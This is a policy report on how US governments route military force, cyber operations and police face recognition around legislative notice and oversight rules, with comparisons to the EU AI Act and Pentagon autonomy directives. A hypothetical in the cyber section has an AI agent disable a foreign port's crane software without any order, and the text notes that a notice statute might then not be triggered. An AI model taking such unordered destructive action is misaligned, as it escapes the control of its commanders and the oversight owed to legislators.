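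The most direct evidence about the cap comes from an unnamed embassy official who attended the State Department's discussions. He told the Los Angeles Times that the department had considered being "totally virtuous" and counting foreign employees, but decided against it after a "hotly debated" discussion and after raising the issue with some members of Congress. By mid-2001 the department expected to have nearly 300 Americans in the programme by December. Other officials pointed out that many of the foreigners were Colombian secretaries and drivers, and that without the Colombians the total would have stayed below 300 even with the other foreign pilots included. The department therefore knowingly chose the count that gave it more room. The cap didn't cover the foreign pilots, but the record doesn't establish that the department hired them for that reason.

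The Army used contractors to maintain its helicopters in Afghanistan because of the troop ceiling, as Nicholson acknowledged. Neither cost nor skill explains the choice. The Army had already trained its own mechanics and was still paying them at home, and Federal News Network reports that they could have done the work for a fraction of the contractors' price. Because the White House had set the ceiling, Nicholson's testimony is evidence of working around a president's limit, not of hiding a deployment from Congress.

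## Drones and cyber operations, 2013 to 2026

Contractors and partner forces take on the danger of a mission, and the War Powers Resolution doesn't count them. Drones and cyber operations can remove most of the danger to the people carrying out the mission, since a drone's pilot may be on another continent and a military hacker may work from an office. The Obama administration gave low risk to Americans as one of its reasons for saying that its part in the Libyan war didn't amount to "hostilities". In 2025 the Trump administration based almost its whole case on that reason.

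### Strikes on boats

On 2 September 2025 American forces began a series of strikes, which Congress had not authorised, on boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs through the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. President Trump reported the first strike to Congress two days later, which set the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline at 3 November. By 2 November, 15 strikes had killed 65 people, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*.

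On Thursday 30 October T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told a few members of both chambers that the strikes could continue because they were not hostilities. Lyngaas's *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn’t need its approval for military strikes* attributes this account to two congressional sources. An unnamed senior official then justified the position to reporters by saying that even the broadest reading of the law concerned "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*. The strikes came mostly from unmanned aircraft, launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone aboard.

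The wording of the Resolution gives this reading some support. The Resolution applies when a president introduces forces "into hostilities", which suggests sending people somewhere they might be shot at. In a 1975 letter to Congress, the State Department's legal adviser defined hostilities as situations where American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. That definition doesn't cover firing a missile at a boat that can't fire back.

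But Harold Koh's defence of the Libyan operation had relied on four limits together. The argument about the boats, as officials described it, relies on only one of them, the limited danger to Americans. It would allow a president to kill any number of people for any length of time, as long as they couldn't fight back.

Critics rely partly on history. Congress passed the Resolution just after a fight over the bombing of Cambodia, so an article in Just Security argues that it isn't credible that members meant to leave out air strikes. This is convincing for crewed aircraft, because the enemy could shoot the crews down, but it doesn't settle whether the Resolution covers drones. Presidents have also reported strikes launched from a safe distance, such as President Clinton's 1998 cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan. Those reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because the strikes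 ended long before any deadline and the president gave up nothing by reporting them.

The administration's own conduct is harder to explain. The boats were in international waters, so the September strike didn't send troops into another country, and only hostilities could have required a report. The administration could say it reported the strike as a courtesy. But it had also told Congress that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with the smugglers, a claim it needed to justify killing them. The House committee that wrote the 1973 bill had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it wanted a broader term.

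The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2026) points out that Congress's 2020 resolution on Iran described the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani as hostilities. Trump vetoed the resolution, so it isn't law, but it contradicts the official's claim about how people had understood "hostilities".

On the day of the deadline, the White House also cited a 1984 opinion, according to Roll Call's *WH* (2025). In the quoted passage, the opinion rejects the view that the Resolution is a legally binding definition of the president's authority to deploy forces. That argument concerns whether Congress can limit the president and does not address whether a drone strike counts as hostilities.

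Legislators had trouble getting the full reasoning. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee released two letters they had sent asking the Pentagon for its orders and legal rationale. The Pentagon answered that it had shown them several of the documents. Senate resolutions to stop the strikes failed. A narrow definition of "hostilities" also weakens such resolutions, because Congress's fast procedure is for removing forces from hostilities, and a president who denies that there are any can claim that there are no forces to remove.

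### The clock in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Americans were in danger, and 13 service members had died by early May. The administration therefore couldn't reuse the argument about the boats, but it could argue from the 1975 definition that hostilities are exchanges of fire and so end when the firing stops.

The 60 days ran out on 1 May. That day Trump wrote to Congress that he had ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, that the two sides had not exchanged fire since, and that the hostilities "have terminated". Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* notes that Trump openly conceded in the letter that hostilities had begun, which presidents usually avoid doing. He also didn't call the 60-day limit unconstitutional in the letter, though he had suggested earlier that day that it was.

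The letter's claim of a complete break in the fighting was doubtful even under the executive's own definition. The navy was blockading Iran's ports, and on 19 April a destroyer had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship before marines seized it. On 4 May American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats. The next day General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. Under the House committee's broader definition, which included confrontations without shooting, a blockade alone would count.

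Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended the executive in June, telling colleagues, "We are not in hostilities," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He argued that the United States had almost the same number of forces in the region as it always keeps there. But the first trigger in the Resolution doesn't depend on numbers, and a force of normal size can enforce a blockade. A better defence is that the House committee's definition appears only in its report. Just Security's article concedes that Congress would have had a much stronger case if it had put the definition in the law.

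Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran on 17 June, accused Iran of violating it, and resumed strikes on 7 July. His letter notifying Congress was dated 10 July, one day after the Resolution's two-day deadline. The administration regarded the letter as opening a new 60-day period, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*. Justin Amash, a former congressman who was a Republican and later a Libertarian, objected that a president can't turn one war into two by pausing it, according to Alaska Native News' *Critics Slam Trump Bid to Restart Legal Clock on Illegal Iran War*.

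The Resolution has no rule on pauses, so its text does not settle the dispute. Amash's reading fits the law's purpose better, because under the administration's reading a president could get another 60 days from each ceasefire that breaks down. Even on the administration's count, the second period ended in early September. The extra 30 days for a safe withdrawal would have ended in early October, and in November the Senate was still voting on whether to end the war.

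Support in Congress for ending the Iran war grew over the year. Rand Paul was the only Republican senator who backed the first resolution in March (JURIST, *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran*, 2026). The next month, a resolution lost by one vote in the House (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *House narrowly rejects resolution directing Trump to end ‘hostilities’ in Iran*, 2026). Four Republicans in each chamber helped pass the June resolution (FBC News and Michigan Public, *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war*, 2026).

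The House passed two more resolutions, one in July (Michigan Public's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war* (2026)) and one in September, when seven Republicans voted in favour (CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*). Nine days after the September vote, the Senate came within one vote of passing one too, according to *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026). The table lists the main votes, for and against.

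| 2026 | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| March | 212–219 | 47–53 |
| April | 213–214 | Rejected |
| June | 215–208 | 50–48 |
| July | 214–208 | 47–49 |
| September | 220–204 | 49–50 |
| November | No vote | 48–51 |

The two chambers did not pass the same resolution until June. The White House disputed the resolution's legal force and dismissed its passage because two Republican senators had been absent, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

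Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* reports that the November elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 House seats from January 2027. These majorities are 11 senators and 32 representatives short of what Democrats would need to override a veto without Republican votes.

### Notice of lethal operations

Congress has also written duties that don't depend on any danger to Americans. In December 2013, when drone strikes outside recognised battlefields had become common, it passed what is now section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The defence secretary must notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military operation". The duty now covers three kinds of operation:

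1. a lethal or capture operation that targets specific people, whether the US armed forces conduct it or a foreign partner does so in coordination with them;
2. an operation by the armed forces in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners;
3. an operation by the armed forces to free someone from hostile foreign forces.

A drone strike on a named militant triggers the duty to give notice even if the drone's pilot is in Nevada. A partner's raid can also trigger it, so the Pentagon can't always avoid giving notice by having a partner carry out the operation. The section covers only military operations under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, so it doesn't apply to CIA strikes, but a covert strike requires a presidential finding.

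Congress has revised the definition repeatedly. The first version left out operations in a theatre of major hostilities. In 2018 Congress excluded Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq by name, and in 2021 it removed that exclusion. The 2018 revision may also have narrowed the duty by accident. Previously, a partner's operation counted only if it targeted a specific person, and the new wording seems to apply that condition to American operations too. A strike on a boat whose crew nobody has identified might then not count. It could still count as self-defence, which would fit the administration's claim that the smugglers had attacked the United States. In that case, the strike would require notice within two days even if it isn't "hostilities".

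Such a notice gives legislators facts they can use, but it comes after the deaths and does not trigger a deadline for ending the operation.

### Notice of cyber operations

A cyber attack can cut off a city's electricity without killing anyone directly, so section 130f would often miss it. Section 395, which dates from 2017, requires a similar notice within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". The U.S. Code makes the definition depend on several conditions, all of which an operation must meet:

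1. The US armed forces carry it out.
2. It is an offensive or defensive cyber operation.
3. Its intended result is a "cyber effect" against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, including the country's armed forces and its proxy forces elsewhere.
4. American forces are not in hostilities with the target, or the United States hasn't publicly acknowledged that they are.
5. It has a medium or high rating on at least one of five measures, or the secretary decides that it warrants notice.

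Four of the five measures are forecasts: the expected collateral effects (harm beyond the target), the intelligence that the operation would gain or lose, the chance of political retaliation, and the chance of detection when the unit means to stay hidden. The forecast of retaliation comes from an assessment in the operation's own plan, so the people who want to carry out the operation can influence whether Congress hears of it. The fifth measure, the collateral effects that actually result, is the most useful for overseers because harm from a spreading virus counts even if planners predicted that the virus wouldn't spread.

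The fourth condition borrows the word "hostilities" from the War Powers Resolution. A narrow definition of the word helps the president avoid the Resolution's 60-day limit, but it increases the number of cyber operations that the Pentagon must report. In his letter of 1 May, Trump acknowledged hostilities with Iran up to 7 April but denied that there had been any since. On that account, section 395 would have required the Pentagon to report a cyber attack on an Iranian ministry in late April, if it met the other conditions, but not the same attack in March.

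Even an operation that meets all five conditions needs no notice under section 395 if it is a consensual exercise or a covert action.

Section 394 classes a clandestine military operation in cyberspace as a "traditional military activity". This exempts it from the 1991 law on covert action, so the president doesn't have to sign a finding. A covert operation is usually one that hides its sponsor. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* describes "clandestine" as a method that both soldiers and intelligence agencies use. Section 394 blurs the difference, because its definition of a clandestine operation includes those in which the United States never means to acknowledge its role. The president or the defence secretary must have authorised the operation for one of several purposes, but one of these covers whatever either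 official directs, so this requirement rules out very little.

Section 394 thus settled, in the Pentagon's favour, much of the old argument about whether a secret military hack is a "traditional military activity". In return, the defence committees receive a quarterly briefing on military operations in cyberspace, including clandestine ones, and under the U.S. Code section 394 doesn't affect the 48-hour notices. The intelligence committees no longer receive a finding, and the defence committees normally learn of an attack only after it has happened.

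Section 396 applies to cyber weapons. When a military department has reviewed a cyber capability and approved its use as a weapon under international law, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of each such use. This duty does not use risk ratings, but it has the same exceptions as section 395 for exercises and covert action.

### An AI agent in a foreign network

Suppose a US military cyber unit tells an AI agent to enter the network of a state-owned port in a country the United States isn't fighting. The agent copies shipping records for a month. Then the commander orders it to disable the software that controls the cranes. The unit acts under Title 10, and the defence secretary has approved the whole operation as clandestine.

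Nobody has to notify Congress when the secretary approves the operation or when the agent enters the network. Section 394 removes the need for a finding, and the War Powers Resolution hardly applies, because no soldier enters the country and nobody exchanges fire. While the agent only copies records, section 395 probably doesn't apply either. The section doesn't define "cyber effect", but military planners generally use the phrase for disrupting or altering a system, and copying does neither. The defence committees should hear about the month of copying at the next quarterly briefing.

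Once the unit is ordered to disable the cranes, it intends a cyber effect against a country, so whether section 395 requires notice depends on the risk ratings. If planners rated every risk as low, the secretary may choose to give notice but must do so only if the damage turns out worse than they predicted. Under section 396, if a military department has approved the agent as a weapon, the secretary must give notice within 48 hours of its use against the cranes, whatever the ratings. That duty doesn't arise if the Pentagon has classed the agent as an intelligence tool and never reviewed it as a weapon.

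Section 130f would not normally apply, since the agent's task isn't to kill or capture anyone. But the section's second category covers any operation in self-defence, lethal or not. If the unit disabled the cranes to stop an attack on American forces, the secretary might have to give notice under section 130f as well.

An agent could also act without an order. Suppose that during the month of copying it decides the crane software is in its way and shuts it down. The effect is the same as if a human had ordered the shutdown, but section 395 covers only operations "intended" to cause an effect, and no human intended this one. A lawyer could argue that the Pentagon therefore doesn't have to give notice within 48 hours of an accident that stopped a foreign port. Someone could reply that the unit is responsible for what its agent sets out to do, but the statute doesn't specify whose intention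 counts. Congress last amended section 395 in January 2021, according to Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 10*. Its drafters had little reason then to think about software that chooses its own steps.

If the CIA ran the agent, the month of copying would count as intelligence gathering. The agency would have to keep the intelligence committees informed if the copying was significant, but it wouldn't need a presidential finding. Disabling the cranes while hiding the American role would most likely be covert action, so the president would have to sign a finding first and would normally have to notify Congress before the attack. Congress would therefore learn of the attack sooner if the CIA carried it out than if the armed forces did, which gives an administration a reason to assign such work to the military.

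If a private company supplies the model and soldiers run the agent, the armed forces are still carrying out the operation, so all the military duties apply. If the company's own staff run the agent from the company's servers under a Pentagon contract, section 395 arguably doesn't apply, because it covers only operations that the armed forces carry out. The Pentagon would have to explain why attacking a foreign port isn't work that procurement rules reserve for officials, but it wouldn't have to explain this to Congress. Section 396 is harder to avoid this way, because it applies to the use of an approved weapon and doesn't specify who must use it. The company could still trigger the notice if it attacked the port with an agent the Pentagon had approved, but not if it used its own unreviewed agent.

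## Police and civilian AI, 2016 to 2026

In the port example, a company's AI agent could do work that soldiers would have had to report. Police in several American cities have similarly relied on outsiders for face recognition software, which compares a face in a photo or video with a database and suggests who it might be. Their cities had banned or restricted the software, so officers got results from neighbouring forces, a state office or a private camera network. These cases are unusually well documented because journalists and researchers have since obtained emails, counts and official replies.

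### City ordinances

Santa Clara County in California passed an early surveillance ordinance in 2016, and other American cities and counties followed. These laws require police to get the elected council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. One of these laws, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), covers software and devices meant to collect or process information about identifiable people. Its examples include face recognition, crime forecasting and tools for breaking into computers, so it would cover many of the AI agents a police force might want.

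A city department needs approval before it does any of five things:

1. seeks money for the technology, including grants and donations;
2. acquires or borrows it, even for free;
3. uses it for a purpose, in a manner or in a place that the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, hasn't approved;
4. agrees with an outside body to acquire, share or use it;
5. agrees, in writing or orally, that an outside body or person will regularly supply data gathered with it.

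The last two triggers directly cover delegation. Unlike section 395, the San Francisco rule can apply when someone else runs the system, because regularly receiving data from it is enough to trigger the rule.

To get approval, the department writes an impact report on how the technology works, what it costs, how it might affect civil liberties and other governments' experience with it. A city technology committee turns the report into a policy, which sets out the permitted uses, who may see the data and the penalties for breaking the rules. After a public hearing, the Board votes on the policy as an ordinance. The department must then report every year on how it used the technology, who it shared data with, what it cost and whether anyone violated the policy.

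The 2019 ordinance had a large exception. The district attorney and the sheriff could each exempt a purchase from the rules by certifying that it was necessary for an investigation or prosecution. They also had to explain how the rules would obstruct their work, or declare that even an explanation would obstruct it. The Board could then only hold a hearing and ask them to attend.

In March 2024 San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which weakened the rule for the police. The amended San Francisco Administrative Code lets the police use a new technology for up to a year before they submit a policy, and then continue unless the Board passes an ordinance disapproving it. Previously, the police had to wait if the Board did nothing. The voters thus chose the same reversal that *Chadha* forced on Congress.

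### Borrowed searches in San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance banned city departments from using face recognition or information that came from it, so having someone else run the search did not avoid the ban. Austin's council did the same in 2020, but allowed use in cases of imminent danger with the city manager's approval.

Officers in both cities asked nearby agencies to run facial recognition searches for them anyway, MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post. San Francisco's police made at least five requests to the police in nearby Daly City and to a "fusion centre", an office where several law enforcement agencies share intelligence. None produced a match. Austin's police received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb with access to Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of images from social media and other websites. Between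 May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander police at least six times to ask for a search. One detective wrote that his robbery unit had referred him to the Leander officer who ran most of the searches.

San Francisco's police spokesman said that the requests had violated the ordinance and that the department hadn't authorised them, but the city imposed no consequences on the department. Austin's police department said that nobody had authorised the searches and that it would review them. Both bans covered the software's results as well as the software itself, so the requests breached them, and better drafting wouldn't have prevented the breaches.

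Unrequested results are harder to deal with. In at least seven of the Austin cases, it wasn't clear that anyone had explicitly asked Leander for a search. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, told MacMillan that the city's police commonly sent photos of suspects to other forces, which might then search for the faces on their own initiative. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But in 2020 a regional intelligence centre gave San Francisco's police a face recognition lead that the police said they hadn't requested. The centre's director said that if his analysts identify a possible murderer, "we are not going to just sit on it".

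San Francisco lets city departments receive information from facial recognition by accident, as long as they didn't ask for it and they record it in their annual report. This compromise is sensible, because a city can hardly order detectives to disregard a murder suspect's name once they have it, but it relies on the police to admit when they asked.

San Francisco also changed the wording of its ban after 2019. After Proposition E, the code prohibits face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Other revised clauses cover products with built-in face recognition, so the aim was probably to let officials keep ordinary phones. But a lawyer could now argue that the ban doesn't cover a search on Daly City's computers. A lawyer could also argue that it does, because a San Francisco officer would normally read the result on a city computer.

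San Francisco's police had to disclose their searches in the annual report, which is some evidence that the reporting duty works. Austin's searches came to light through public records requests and anonymous sources. Both counts are minimums, because investigators rarely mention face recognition in police reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it. The counts could be small because most officers obeyed the bans or because most searches left no trace.

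Outsiders have also used San Francisco's surveillance systems. 48 Hills (2026), a local news site, cites an earlier report that agencies from other states had searched the city's licence plate database more than 1.6 million times, in violation of California law. At least 19 of the searches related to federal immigration enforcement. A police audit in May 2026 found nearly 300 more "improper inquiries" over the previous year. The article also quotes an opponent of the city's policy who says his side is suing over violations of the face recognition ban.

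### New Orleans and Project NOLA

New Orleans banned face recognition, predictive policing and two other technologies in 2020, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. In July 2022, during a rise in violent crime, the council allowed the police to request face recognition searches for certain investigations.

The council then drafted an ordinance that would have required a judge's approval for each of those searches. It dropped the requirement after judges at the criminal court objected that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked, as The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reported. The remaining rules mainly required notification. The police had to send each request to the state's fusion centre and report every quarter to the chair of the council's criminal justice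 committee.

Under this procedure, at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Investigators complained that it was slow, and police records showed only one case since October 2022 in which it helped produce an arrest. Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, was much faster. It has access to about 5,000 cameras in the city, more than 200 of which can recognise faces. When a camera spotted someone on the group's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

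The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) found that the network had played a role in dozens of arrests since early 2023, none of which appeared in the department's reports to the council. The ordinance allowed face recognition only in investigations of violent crime and prohibited its use as a general "surveillance tool", but at least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges. Project NOLA claims a part in at least 34 arrests, but nobody outside the group can verify the number or say how many matches were wrong.

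Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, after a captain raised concerns and two months after the Post began asking for records. A police spokesman said the department didn't "own, rely on, manage, or condone" the use of Project NOLA's AI. The city's chief prosecutor, Jason Williams, argued that a call from Lagarde was no different from a tip from a neighbour who sees a crime from her window. Project NOLA had no contract with the city and received no money from it.

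Williams's comparison works for unsolicited tips, but police often went to Lagarde for help. In 2024, a detective investigating a phone theft sent him pictures of the suspect, and Lagarde used face recognition to suggest a name. After police obtained a warrant, he added the man to the watch list, and the cameras detected him within days. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not the face recognition. A police sergeant replied that the detective had asked only for video of the suspect, and that Lagarde sometimes exaggerates his technology's role.

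Kirkpatrick concluded the alerts had probably violated the ordinance, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. The ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, agrees. Its advocacy director told Michigan Public (2025) that the law allowed some face recognition but not a live system run by a third party.

San Francisco's fifth trigger would have fitted the arrangement better, because it covers oral agreements for a regular supply of data. Even so, Project NOLA could have said that it had no agreement and sent the alerts voluntarily.

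During the pause, Project NOLA's staff continued to receive the alerts and told officers about them by phone, text and email. The pause also didn't affect agencies that the city doesn't control. Lagarde told Axios in September 2025 that he was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). A proposal to let the city's police use live face recognition had failed the month before, when one of its sponsors withdrew it.

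Officers lost access to the ordinary cameras that September because of a separate dispute over crime footage that had reached a television company. Project NOLA restored access after Kirkpatrick met its leadership on 4 November. The live face alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

Emails obtained by the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber show that officers were still sending Lagarde photos in November so he could locate suspects with face recognition. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, infers that the practice probably continued into 2026, though he concedes he has no proof. The police dismissed Wollenweber's complaints, saying that sending a photo to Project NOLA wasn't a "use" of face recognition. If so, the ordinance restricts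 very little, because New Orleans police have no face recognition software of their own and even their official procedure is to send a picture to someone else.

Under the New Orleans Police Department's undated draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, a lieutenant would have to approve each request for face recognition in writing, and officers would have to log requests made through "any outside entity". These duties would depend on the request, which police control, so officers couldn't excuse a missing entry by saying that someone else ran the software. The draft leaves unclear whether the rules would cover alerts that police didn't request.

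In August 2026 the New Orleans council voted for quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). A month later, a local campaigner wrote in an opinion article for The Lens, *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026), that the police were logging hardly any information about most of their drone flights and that nobody had been held accountable for breaking the face recognition rules. If the campaigner is right about the logs, the new reports could be as incomplete as the old ones on face recognition.

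### Europe's rule on live face recognition

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives courts and independent authorities the role that the New Orleans judges declined. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification (by bodily features, such as a face) in publicly accessible places, except for three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, or to look for suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

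The exceptions don't authorise anything by themselves. A member state must first pass a national law with detailed rules, and it may permit fewer uses than the Act does, or none. Where national law permits live face recognition, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The police assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an urgent case, they may register it later.
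2. They apply to a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision is binding. It may approve only what is strictly necessary, with limits on the time, the place and the people sought.
3. In a justified emergency, they may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.
4. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.
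5. They notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, of each use. These authorities report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes totals.

These rules are much stronger than a quarterly report to a council committee, though none of the notices has to go to a parliament. The emergency procedure is the weakest part, because police can make an arrest within minutes of an alert, and deleting the data a day later doesn't undo the arrest. Enforcement also depends on each state, which decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

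The Act covers delegation by defining "law enforcement" to include activities carried out by police "or on their behalf". If a group like Project NOLA watched a European city's streets for suspects whom detectives had named, the detectives would almost certainly need approval. A group that made its own watch list and volunteered the results would have a better argument that it wasn't acting for the police, although data protection law might stop it anyway.

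Article 5 would not cover most of the San Francisco and Austin searches, because officers there used stored pictures. A separate rule in the AI Act requires approval for searches after the event, either beforehand or within 48 hours. But it exempts the initial identification of a suspect based on verifiable facts about the crime, and many of the American requests were for that purpose. Biometric Update notes that the EU has agreed to postpone the Act's provisions on high-risk systems, which include this rule.

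Member states have taken different approaches. In July 2025 police in Frankfurt began using live face recognition around the main railway station under a Hesse state law that requires a judge's order. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament extended police face recognition to minor offences, including attendance at a banned assembly, and made it possible to ban Pride marches. Hungarian police send pictures to a state forensic institute, which runs the search.

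Minor offences fall far below the four-year threshold, so Hungary's law is compatible with Article 5 only if these searches don't count as "real-time". Civil liberties groups argued that the system could work fast enough to count. The Act's definition partly supports them, because it includes "limited short delays" to prevent avoidance, but it sets no limit in minutes or hours for what counts as short.

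### What Article 2 leaves out

A European government that wants to avoid Article 5 altogether would look at Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. Under Article 2, the Act doesn't affect member states' powers over national security, "regardless of the type of entity" that a state entrusts with the work. It also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever body carries out the activity.

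Many of the American rules bind only a named agency, whereas the exemption in Article 2 of the EU's AI Act depends on the purpose of the work. When an exempt intelligence service hires a company, the company is therefore exempt for that work too. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, that EU privacy law still applied when a state ordered telecoms companies to give data to its security services. The AI Act's wording makes it much harder to argue that the Act applies to AI contractors in the same way.

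The word "exclusively" does limit the exemption. If a company scans the crowds at a railway station for foreign spies on behalf of an intelligence service, Article 5 doesn't apply. If the police then use the same system to look for burglars, Article 5 does apply, because under the Act's preamble a system comes within the Act's scope when someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily. But the intelligence service might notice a wanted burglar while looking for spies and tell the police. The police would then have received a tip, much like the ones in San Francisco, and could say that they hadn't used the system.

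The Act doesn't define national security, so the government concerned first decides whether a use falls under the exemption. A court can review that decision if a case reaches it. But the Act doesn't require a government to tell anyone that it is relying on the exemption, so it is difficult to establish how often member states have done so.

A separate and narrower exemption covers international organisations and the authorities of non-EU countries when they use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its members. To qualify, they must provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Interpol, the international police organisation, could therefore run a face search for a European force without itself having to follow the Act. According to the preamble, the European force remains responsible for using the result lawfully. A NATO targeting system would instead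 rely on the exclusion for military purposes.

### Civilian agencies in the United States

In the United States, the executive branch wrote the rules for its own agencies' use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. It covers AI that civilian agencies use or that others use on their behalf, so hiring a vendor doesn't exempt a system from the rules.

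The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain uses qualify, including identifying people by their faces in public places. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, keep human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact systems that do not meet these requirements.

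An agency has several ways to avoid these duties. It can argue that an AI recommendation isn't a "principal basis" for an official's decision because it is only one factor, even if the official nearly always follows it. Its chief AI officer can also determine in writing that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't. Small pilot projects can be exempt for a limited time.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, review it every year and publish a summary. This rule is better than many of the waiver rules in the statutes on war and arms sales, because each waiver leaves a public record. But the agency that wants the system also judges the risk and grants the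 waiver, and no outside body has to approve it.

Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, a duty Congress put into law in 2022 for five years. Legislators can learn from the inventories that a system exists, though often only after an agency has begun using it. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish one, and M-25-21 excludes AI in national security systems. Some of the 2026 bills would restrict the military's use of AI for domestic surveillance.

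GAO examined an earlier round of inventories in December 2023. Twenty agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five gave complete information about each use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, and two included projects that the agencies later decided weren't AI. The audit predates M-25-21 and checked the entries agencies had made, which is much easier than finding the systems they had left out.

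## Rules for military AI, 2012 to 2025

The White House wrote the AI rules for civilian agencies, and the Pentagon wrote its own for autonomous weapons. Since 2023 Congress has required the Pentagon to report on how it applies and changes its autonomous weapons rules, but hasn't put those rules into law. The Pentagon can therefore change what it has to report by rewriting its policy.

### Which weapons need approval

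Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted it, writes in *Noteworthy* that its first major update came in January 2023. The updated directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

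Suppose the Army wants a drone that can recognise tanks. If an operator picks out a particular column of tanks and the drone steers itself to them, it is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to patrol a valley and destroy any enemy tank it finds, it is autonomous, because the operator has chosen a class of target rather than a specific group. A drone built to work both ways needs the same approval as an autonomous one.

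The directive doesn't ban either kind, although Lawfare notes that people inside and outside the Pentagon have often believed it bans some weapons. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a commander can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and no one has to control it by hand.

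Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. For most programmes, formal development begins after a review of the preliminary design. Fielding means making the weapon available for operations, not just for tests or exercises. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The under secretary for research and engineering also signs before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment also signs before fielding.

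Before development, the officials check that the weapon's design will keep attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that testing plans and a preliminary legal review exist. Before fielding, they check the results of realistic tests, the final legal review and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If the Pentagon later changes the algorithms, targets or missions beyond what the earlier approval covered, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

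Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to act autonomously;
2. weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and an operator can stop them;
3. weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, on the same two conditions;
4. autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

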